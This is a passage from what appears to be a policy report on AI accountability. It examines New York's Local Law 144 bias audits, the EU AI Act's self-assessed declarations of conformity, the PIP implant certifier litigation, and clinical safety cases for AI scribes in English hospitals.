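| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues don't conclude that 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent their notices by email. An employer could also have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or had an audit done and kept it private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

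Much of the problem comes from the definition of a covered tool, which depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer in the study published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

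The 18 audits included 13 different reports, since some employers had posted the same one as their vendor. The published results were very good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion interview study by Groves and colleagues, people who worked in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below that level.

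Employers with bad results may not publish them. Several audit firms told Groves and colleagues about clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. If 50 of 100 audited tools had a ratio below 0.8, and employers withheld the audits for 45 of those 50, the public would see 55 audits, only five of them with a low ratio.

The law gives employers a reason to withhold a low ratio. Publishing it may give evidence to a federal regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer. If they withhold it and the city finds out, they risk a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year. Wright and colleagues suspect that lawyers sometimes advise clients to take that risk. They also found an employer that had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

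### Auditors at work

The city left most of the method to the auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules don't settle how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. According to Wright and colleagues, employers mostly lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the vendor's training data or the software's inner workings. An auditor can still calculate every required ratio from a spreadsheet of applicants and outcomes. That makes the audit inexpensive, but the auditor depends on whoever supplied the spreadsheet.

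The employer also largely decides the audit's scope. An employer that decides its tool isn't covered never has to hire an auditor. One that hires an auditor can limit the records used to a particular region or period, although the department says the audit should explain why.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their firm, Eticas.ai, built to carry out the law's required tests. The calculation is simple enough to automate, but a program can divide 0.30 by 0.40 without detecting that the employer left half its applicants out of the file. They list the reliability of the data and the inclusion of different demographic groups among the issues they encountered.

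New York's rules don't require a bias auditor to give an overall opinion on whether the tool is fair, so the auditor has no opinion to withhold, unlike a financial auditor. The auditor can leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must give a reason, and the summary must still show the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted 20% of the ratios under the 2% rule, mostly for Indigenous groups. An audit of the property company Lendlease by the firm Holistic AI gave no ratios by race or ethnicity.

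The exception makes statistical sense. If a tool selects one of three applicants from a group, the ratio is almost no evidence of how the tool treats that group. But the exception also leaves the smallest groups with the least information, however badly the tool may treat them.

### The Comptroller checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site.

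The complaints system may help explain the low number. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Even if the hotline worked, few applicants would know that an employer had used a tool without telling them.

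The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but it had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office about them. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

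All 32 companies were on lists of employers that had already published an audit, so no review of them could have found an employer that used a covered tool without publishing an audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much beyond responding to complaints. That isn't very reassuring when most test complaints were misdirected. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

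Accounts differ on whether the law lets the department investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it does not. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that it does, but that the department rarely used this power.

After the review, Sam Levine, previously head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. His early campaigns concerned hidden fees, subscriptions and the treatment of delivery workers, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By November the department had more money and staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

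The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. It is less clear whether the department now checks bias audits more thoroughly. As late as August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

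### A correct number and no claim

An employer can comply with every part of Local Law 144 without anyone saying that its tool is fit for use:

| Question | Who must answer it under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Does the law cover this tool? | The employer decides, and need not publish its reasons |
| Has anyone audited it in the past year? | The employer |
| What are the impact ratios? | The auditor calculates them and the employer publishes them |
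| Is a ratio of 0.75 acceptable? | Nobody |
| Does a high score predict good work? | Nobody |

The department checks whether the audit and notices exist and meet the rules. It refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces a different law. An employer may have to defend its choice of tool to the commission, but only after someone complains.

An accountability artifact would make the employer commit itself earlier. The head of recruitment might sign a statement that the company interviews the top 20% of scorers, that high scorers among last year's recruits performed better, and that it knows group B's ratio is 0.75. The statement would have to explain why the company considers that ratio acceptable and what would make it stop using the tool. An applicant or regulator could dispute any of these points, but they can challenge a correctly calculated ratio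 only by disputing the data behind it.

There is still a good case for the narrow duty. If the city only told employers to use fair tools, every employer could claim to comply, and the department would have to define "fair" before it could disagree. Under Local Law 144, anyone with the published counts can check the calculation. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations among 32 companies because the rules specify what an audit must contain and what an employer must post.

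Illinois and Connecticut have chosen differently. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, a much broader duty. But a rejected applicant who suspects such an effect doesn't have the employer's selection rates. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's framework but requires notices instead of bias audits. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim, so employers will still have some reason to test.

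Wright and colleagues criticize the New York law but also see some value in it. They think its most likely benefit is that employers have to pause to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them.

The weakness of this defence is that compliance is easy to check only once somebody knows which employers the law covers. An outsider can verify a published ratio in seconds but has no way to check an employer's statement that the score was only its second most important criterion. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result, and would require employers to publish their audits in a standard format in one place. Auditors would still have only one calculation to do, but employers would find it much harder to justify a missing audit.

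They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they accept that any particular figure would be somewhat arbitrary. A minimum alone could give employers with low ratios even more reason to hide them, so the city would first need a reliable way to find out which employers use the tools.

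## The EU declaration of conformity: taking responsibility by signature

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require the company that makes a hiring tool to sign a declaration that the tool meets the Act's requirements. New York's law doesn't require anyone to say that a hiring tool is fit for use. The Act borrows a method that the EU has long used for toys, lifts and medical devices, in which the manufacturer shows that its product meets the legal requirements and a named person signs a declaration of conformity. This applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. General-purpose models have separate duties and their own code of practice.

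Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks applicants for call-centre jobs, and the employers that buy it interview the top fifth. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the employers are deployers. The Act puts most of its duties on the provider, whereas New York puts its duties on the employer. An employer that builds a tool for its own use is also a provider under the Act.

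### Whether the Act covers the tool

The European Commission's *Employment* page gives a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters as an example of a high-risk system. The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because they use its output as a primary input. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* makes the same point about tools that heavily influence who advances. An employer in New York can avoid the audit by giving another criterion more weight than the score, but this would be much less likely to work in the EU. The Commission's examples also include software that searches CV databases for people to approach, which New York's guidance excludes.

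The Act makes exceptions for narrow procedural tasks, such as scheduling interviews or checking that a lawyer belongs to the bar. The provider decides whether its tool qualifies, so some of New York's problem remains. But under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a provider that relies on an exception must still document its reasoning before the tool goes on sale and register the tool in an EU database. Regulators can start from that database, but it won't include tools whose providers wrongly believe they fall outside the high-risk categories altogether.

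### Testing against thresholds the company chooses

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online text, requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the tool is in use. The provider has to identify and reduce the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It might find that its tool marks down people with career gaps, which would disadvantage parents, and could then remove those gaps from the inputs. If it finds that some employers are likely to use the tool to choose managers, it could tell customers not to.

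The company must also test the tool before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the tool's purpose. For example, it could ask experienced recruiters to pick out 400 well-qualified people from past applications, then count how many the tool misses by ranking them too low for an interview. The threshold might be 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than 5% of such people, which means it passes if it misses 12 or fewer of the 400. Because the threshold has to be set before the test, the company can't relax it if the tool misses 13.

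A competitor could choose 10% instead of 5%, and its tool would pass with up to 29 misses. Article 9 gives no figure to settle which company is right. It requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and in practice the provider makes that judgement first. Testing gives the number of misses, but somebody at the company has to decide how many qualified people it is willing to see rejected and whether the recruiters' choices were a good standard.

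### The technical file

The company must put its evidence in a file that regulators can inspect. *Annex IV* of the Act lists the contents, which include:

- the tool's intended purpose and version, and what it is designed to optimise for
- where the training data came from, and how the company selected and labelled it
- test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons"
- expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups of people
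- reasons why the chosen metrics suit this tool
- foreseeable unintended outcomes, and the human oversight the tool needs
- a plan for monitoring the tool after sale.

Small and medium-sized companies can supply these on a simplified form.

Signing a test report is easy to confuse with signing the declaration. An engineer who signs a report that the tool missed 11 of 400 people is vouching for that result. The engineer hasn't agreed that the tool should go on sale, and may not know which employers will buy it.

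Several items in the file need an argument as well as test results. If the company measures success by agreement with recruiters' past choices, it has to explain why copying those choices is a sensible aim. It must also describe any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements, such as accepting slightly more misses overall for a better impact ratio, the comparison of selection rates that New York requires. Tests can measure both effects, but a person has to decide which trade-off to make and write down the reasons.

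### Who checks the file

Before signing, the company must complete a conformity assessment. Under *Article 43*, the provider of a hiring tool does this itself, without an outside body, through a procedure called internal control. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the company to verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its technical file, and check that its development process and monitoring plan match the file.

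The other route involves a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. This route applies to only one group of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in themselves: biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. Providers of these systems can still choose internal control if they have fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for those products, which often require an outside body.

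The hiring tool is not subject to the assessment in *Annex VII*, in which a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file separately and must approve both. The notified body can obtain the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. It also carries out periodic audits after approval. This assessment is considerably more extensive than a New York bias audit, in which the auditor works from a spreadsheet of applicants.

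On either route, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, whereas New York's rules don't cover changes made between annual audits. A system that keeps learning after sale doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider described in the technical file beforehand. The ranking company could plan to retrain its model every month within stated limits. Someone would first have to set those limits, and the company would have to show that the retrained versions stay within them.

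### The declaration

The company then draws up its declaration, and by doing so it "shall assume responsibility for compliance" with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (*Article 47*). It must keep the declaration up to date, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years after the tool goes on the market.

Annex V requires the declaration to identify the tool and the provider, and to state that the tool conforms with the Act and that the provider issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility". The declaration must also give the name, function and signature of the person who signed it, and indicate on whose behalf they signed. If the tool processes personal data, as a CV ranker does, the declaration must also state that the tool complies with EU data protection law.

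The insurance manager's release form had six items. The declaration covers some of them, and the technical file most of the rest:

| Item | In the declaration | In the technical file |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The tool conforms with the Act | Expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups |
| Scope | Name, type and a traceable reference | Intended purpose and version |
| Evidence and argument | References to any standards used | Test reports, and reasons for the choice of metrics |
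| Known gaps | None required | Limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes |
| Conditions that end its validity | None required | Planned changes and the monitoring plan, but no expiry date |
| Signatory | Name, function and signature | Signatures on the test reports |

A rejected applicant will be able to read the declaration and some of the information in the technical file. Providers must upload the declaration, the tool's intended purpose and its instructions for use to the EU database, most of which is public. The instructions must state the tool's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. The test reports go only to the authorities, so the applicant could learn who signed for the tool and how accurate the company says it is, but couldn't check that figure against the tests.

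The signature binds the company more than the individual. Article 47 makes the provider responsible, and the Act doesn't make the signatory personally liable for fines or require that person to have the power to stop a sale. The provider takes responsibility for complying with the Act, not for everything the tool does, so an applicant who wants compensation for discrimination has to rely on another law.

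Still, the company has made a claim that an authority can test. If the company states in its file that the tool misses fewer than 5% of qualified applicants and the authority finds that it misses 15%, the company can't reply that it only promised to publish a ratio.

### What European standards add

The Act's requirements are general, and European standards are supposed to turn them into specific instructions engineers can follow. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can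 show otherwise. Companies may use other methods, but they must explain in the technical file how those methods meet the requirements.

The first of these standards is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard, meaning one with this legal effect, on 14 October 2026. Standards on other subjects are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's drafts *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, went out for comment in May, and the cybersecurity standard is planned for publication in January 2027.

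| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for AI providers | Published, with presumption of conformity |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI in any organisation | Published internationally in 2023, without presumption of conformity |

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that a draft standard could skip the final vote if their members responded favourably to it. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that comments on such a draft wait for the next version. A company could therefore follow a standard fully while its drafters were already working on known objections to it.

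EN 18286 covers how the company works, and following it creates no presumption that the ranking tool is accurate or fair. The same is true of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that AI companies often cite when they call themselves certified. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks, audit itself and keep improving. An outside certifier checks that it does these things and certifies the organisation.

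That certificate is useful evidence that the company will record complaints and follow them up. But a certifier can confirm that the company holds risk meetings, keeps minutes and investigates failed tests without measuring how many qualified applicants the tool misses. A well-run company can still sell a poor tool, particularly if it has set itself a lenient threshold. Annex VII accordingly requires a notified body to assess the technical file even after approving the quality management system.

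### When the rules start

Providers of hiring tools do not yet have to sign a declaration. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for hiring tools and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending regulation cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

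The rules are more lenient for tools already on the market. If the company sells its ranking tool to one employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model in 2028 and later without a declaration, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. Private employers could therefore be using undeclared tools for years. Most vendors update their software often, so how long their tools remain exempt will depend largely on how large a change regulators consider significant.

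Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mainly gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that postponing the demands doesn't reduce them.

### Whether a company's own word is enough

Other critics think the Act requires too little, because the company that profits from the ranking tool also sets the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the remaining risk and approves the file. Under the accountants' standard ISAE 3000, none of this would count as assurance.

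One argument for self-assessment is that the provider knows its system best. It has the training data and the records of failed versions, and it can change the design when a test goes badly. A notified body would see much of this only through documents the provider wrote. The Act's drafters also thought that product certifiers had too little experience with this kind of risk, so they limited outside assessment for an initial period. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to hiring tools after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

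Knowing a system well doesn't give a company a reason to be candid about it. OpenAI knew more than any outsider about its April 2025 update, including that some of its testers had doubts, and released it anyway. A provider has a stronger reason to be candid because it has to expect that an authority may later read its file.

National market surveillance authorities, which already police unsafe products, can demand the technical file and the data, and can order a provider to correct or withdraw a tool. The Commission's AI Office has this role when the same company makes both the tool and the general-purpose model it is built on. Its officials can enter the company's premises, copy records and question staff. If the company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. Bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain the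 documents through the market surveillance authority. The provider therefore answers to a forum in Bovens's sense.

The main fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, a ceiling that Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?* also gives. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. A small vendor with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000, which is less than New York could in theory fine one employer for a year without an audit.

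These powers deter a company only if it expects somebody to use them. New York's department received only two complaints in two years. The EU has some advantages, since employers will have to tell applicants that they are using a high-risk tool, and anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority. But applicants will rarely know whether the tool ranked them unfairly, so the authorities would need to pick files from the database and read them without waiting for a complaint. The EU gives delays in setting up those authorities as one reason for the postponement.

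The lack of numerical thresholds is easier to defend. The same articles apply to hiring tools, exam marking and credit scoring, and no single error rate would suit all of them. Requiring each company to choose a figure in advance and justify it at least gives the authority something specific to dispute. But until the authorities have decided some cases, a company that sets a maximum error rate of 10% cannot know whether they would accept it, and one that sets 5% may lose customers to a competitor that passes a laxer threshold more comfortably.

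A shortage of notified bodies matters less for the ranking tool, which doesn't need a notified body, than for AI in medical devices. For now, the amendments let bodies already approved under the product laws assess AI in those products, but these bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The shortage could still affect hiring tools indirectly, because the Commission must consider the bodies' capacity before it extends outside assessment to such tools.

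### What a certifier answers for: the PIP breast implants

Outside assessment has weaknesses too, as the scandal over the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) showed. In the EU, implants must be assessed by a notified body. PIP's was the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system and design file. The file described a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French authorities discovered this in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted deceiving the inspectors, and a French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

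PIP was responsible for its implants, but it had gone bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland. One was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012 and claimed €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 but had never examined the company's business records or tested an implant. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel.

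In February 2017, the EU Court of Justice held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and that national law determines when a patient can claim compensation from one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim four months later.

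The French courts took longer and disagreed with one another. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Much of the argument was about warning signs, such as how little approved gel PIP had bought for the number of implants it sold. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

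In these rulings, the courts asked whether TÜV Rheinland had done its own job carefully enough, given what it knew or should have noticed. None of them held it responsible for the implants simply because it had certified PIP. An assurance firm and its client divide responsibility in the same way.

The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, which now require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but doesn't say any must be unannounced. It does give the notified body the provider's test data and the power to run its own tests, so a body that ignored suspicious results would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known.

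A rejected applicant has no certifier to sue over the ranking tool. If the software company went bankrupt, its signed declaration would be worth little to the applicant, who would have to turn to the employer that chose the tool.

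## AI note-taking in English hospitals: what the user organisation signs

A hospital that buys AI note-taking software has to answer for a system it didn't build and usually can't inspect. The supplier chose the model and can change it. Clinicians rely on the notes, and a patient harmed by a bad one will complain to the hospital. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider signs the declaration for its product, whereas health service standards in England call for signed safety cases from both the supplier and the hospital.

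The software, often called an AI scribe or ambient voice technology, transcribes a consultation and drafts a note or letter for the clinician to approve. NHS England, which leads the health service in England, says scribes could save two or three minutes per patient, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*.

### Two safety cases for one product

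The supplier follows a standard called DCB0129, and the hospital follows DCB0160. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, and produce two main documents:

- The hazard log lists the ways the product could harm a patient, with the causes, the controls, and the risk before and after those controls.
- The clinical safety case report uses the log and other evidence to argue that the product is safe enough for its intended use.

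The clinical safety officer approves the report. The hospital's senior management then authorises the deployment and accepts the remaining risk on its behalf. The insurance manager's release form had one signatory for both jobs.

The hospital can't simply adopt the supplier's report, because some hazards depend on where and how people use the scribe. A supplier can measure errors on its own recordings, but it doesn't know that one clinic has a noisy fan or that staff at another paste notes into the record by hand. The *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2023) of BSMHFT, a mental health trust in Birmingham, applies DCB0160 to deploying, using, modifying and decommissioning a system.

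Hospitals should not adopt technology that fails the clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. Legally, however, health bodies need only "have regard to" the standards, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and IT suppliers, but the current versions date from 2018, before those changes.

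Focus groups of suppliers, care providers and safety officers told NHS England in 2025 that the standards had a gap on AI and lacked strong enough means of enforcement. They wanted clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply. A public consultation on revising both standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

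### Scribes in use before approval

NHS England first published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. That June, its national chief clinical information officer warned health organisations that clinicians were already widely using scribes that did not meet the required standards. If doctors install a scribe without the hospital's knowledge, the hospital can't keep a hazard log for it.

In January 2026 NHS England opened a registry that initially listed 19 self-certified suppliers. The current version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health* says that NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks" and endorses none of the suppliers. The hospital still has to obtain the supplier's safety case and write its own. A pilot can last up to four months, but the standards still apply.

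In a more contentious decision on 29 July 2026, the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, confirmed in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises conversations, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. A scribe that saves its own notes and orders tests without review is a device. An ordinary summarising scribe is also a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis", even if the software is identical to a competitor's unregulated product.

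The Royal College of Physicians objected that an AI scribe judges what is important enough to include in a summary, which can influence a diagnosis however the product is advertised. It warned in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that responsibility for omissions would fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports other critics' objection that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

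The registry had required scribes to be registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. Only higher classes need certification by an outside body, so hospitals haven't lost an independent test of these scribes. But makers of medical devices must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. If a scribe isn't a device, its maker doesn't have those legal duties, so the hospital's own monitoring and its contract with the supplier matter more. DCB0129 applies to the supplier whether or not the scribe is a device.

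### An omitted allergy in the hazard log

Suppose a patient tells a hospital doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell, and the AI scribe leaves this out of the note. Another doctor might later read the note and prescribe penicillin. The charity Patient Safety Learning lists a missing allergy among the omissions that can put a patient at immediate risk.

The safety officer has to score this hazard. Hospitals commonly multiply a severity score by a likelihood score, each from 1 to 5. *Risk Matrix* (2023), from RDaSH, a trust in northern England, sets the severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). An allergic reaction can kill, so the officer chooses 5. United Lincolnshire Hospitals' *Risk Scoring Guide* (2018) gives a likelihood score of 2 to a chance between 0.1% and 1%, and 3 to a chance between 1% and 10%. It rates a product of 8 to 10 as moderate and 12 to 16 as high.

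Published error rates are only a rough guide to the likelihood. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Asgari and colleagues at the British scribe company Tortus reported a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, based on 12,999 sentences that clinicians had checked. These rates cover sentences of every kind, and a scribe's error rate for allergies may be higher or lower. They also come from one company's experiments with earlier models.

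The hospital therefore needs a test of its own. Suppose it collects 400 recorded consultations in which a patient mentions a drug allergy, and the scribe omits the allergy from 12 of its drafts, or 3%. If clinicians catch nine out of ten omissions when they review the drafts, the log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note omits a drug allergy that the patient mentioned |
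| Causes | Background noise, an accent the scribe transcribes badly, or a summary that drops the remark |
| Possible harm | Another clinician prescribes the drug and the patient has a severe reaction |
| Initial risk | Severity 5 × likelihood 3 = 15, high |
| Control | The clinician reviews and corrects the draft before approving it |
| Likelihood after the control | 0.3% of consultations in which a patient mentions an allergy, score 2 |
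| Remaining risk | 5 × 2 = 10, moderate |
| Approved by | The clinical safety officer |
| Risk accepted by | The chief medical officer, on behalf of the hospital |

The test gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2% for the scribe's omission rate. The whole range falls in the same likelihood band, so testing the scribe on thousands more consultations would probably leave the initial score at 15. The remaining risk depends on whether clinicians catch nine out of ten omissions, which the test didn't measure. If they catch only half, the rate of uncaught omissions is 1.5% and the score stays at 15.

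The officer also has to specify what the likelihood refers to. Suppose 500 patients a year mention an allergy, and 0.3% of those allergies are still missing from the notes after review. The chance of at least one faulty note in a year is then about 78%. The Lincolnshire guide gives a likelihood score of 5 to anything above 50%, so the same hazard would score 25, the highest possible rating. A manager who sees only "10, moderate" could accept the risk without realising that the hospital should expect one or two such notes a year.

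Both scores are cautious in one respect, because they combine the worst possible harm with the chance of a faulty note. Most faulty notes would hurt nobody. For that harm to happen, a clinician would also have to prescribe that drug, and the patient, the pharmacist and the older records would all have to fail to prevent the mistake. The officer can take those safeguards into account, but needs evidence for each one.

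### Whether clinicians really check

NHS England and the MHRA rely on the clinician's review. In a joint letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), they say users remain responsible for reviewing and approving anything a scribe produces before relying on it for patient care. They also list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the risks for hospitals to consider.

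An omission is probably harder to notice than a false statement. If the note wrongly lists diabetes, the clinician reading it has the word in front of them to question, but they will notice a missing allergy only if they remember it, perhaps after seeing six more patients. NHS England hopes that scribes will make room for more appointments, but if a hospital fills all the saved time with them, clinicians will have less time to read the notes.

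An approval button records that someone clicked it, but not whether they read the draft. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), the UK government's testing framework for public bodies, suggests measuring how often staff override an AI system, and takes a high rate as a possible sign of poor performance or mistrust. For an AI scribe, a rate close to zero should also worry the hospital, because it could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them. The framework also warns that people who act as a safety backstop can lose the skills they need for it. A doctor who has stopped writing notes may become worse at judging what a good note should contain.

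To measure how well the check works, the hospital would have to keep the audio, the draft and the approved note for a sample of real consultations, and have someone compare all three. It would need to tell patients about the recordings and have a legal basis for keeping them. NHS England advises hospitals to ask suppliers how long they keep each kind of data for audit. A hospital whose supplier deletes the audio immediately would struggle to find omissions later.

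Even this audit might not determine the risk score. If clinicians restored nine of the 12 missing allergies, three of the 400 approved notes would still lack one. That is 0.75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.2%, so the true rate could fall on either side of the 1% line between a remaining risk of 10 and one of 15. Clinicians may also read more carefully while they know colleagues are auditing them.

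A better control would depend less on the clinician's memory. The hospital could require staff to enter allergies directly in the allergy field of the patient's record, or ask the supplier to show every mention of an allergy in the transcript beside the draft. The transcript display would still miss an allergy that the scribe had transcribed wrongly. The MHRA expects device makers to reduce risks through design before they rely on warnings, and hospitals could sensibly do the same.

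In the safety case, "clinicians restore at least nine in ten missing allergies, and we will audit this every quarter" is a claim that the audit could disprove, whereas "clinicians review all notes" would only describe a policy. If the audit shows that clinicians catch only half of the missing allergies, senior management has to add a control, restrict the scribe or openly accept a higher risk.

Legally, the hospital can't assume that either the supplier or the doctor who approved the note will bear the cost, though the doctor may still be the easiest person to blame. NHS England warns that liability may fall on the hospital when nobody else is clearly liable or the supplier has too little insurance, because a hospital cannot delegate its duty of care to patients. There is little case law on AI scribes so far. According to MedDeviceGuide, England's health safety investigators are examining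 the use of AI scribes in hospitals and expect to report in summer 2027.

### What public bodies must test and may choose

Other public bodies also rely on AI they bought from suppliers. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) compared 37 documents from UK and EU institutions to see what those institutions expect of public bodies and suppliers. The UK and EU institutions both expect organisations to test AI outputs before use, monitor them, test again after changes and have people review them when the stakes are high. They mostly let the organisations choose the measures and pass marks.

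| Question | UK documents | EU documents |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the measure and the pass mark? | The public body, within its legal duties | The provider |
| Must the system give the same answer each time? | Guidance recommends repeating prompts | The AI Act requires consistent performance but sets no measure |
| Who answers for the outputs? | The body using the tool, even if it bought it | The deployer for its use, the provider for the product's conformity |
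| Who must stop a risky tool? | Guidance covers pausing or stopping, but binding rules don't | The deployer must suspend use, and authorities can order a withdrawal |
| What follows a failed check? | Seldom specified | Fines are possible, though each country decides how far they apply to its public bodies |

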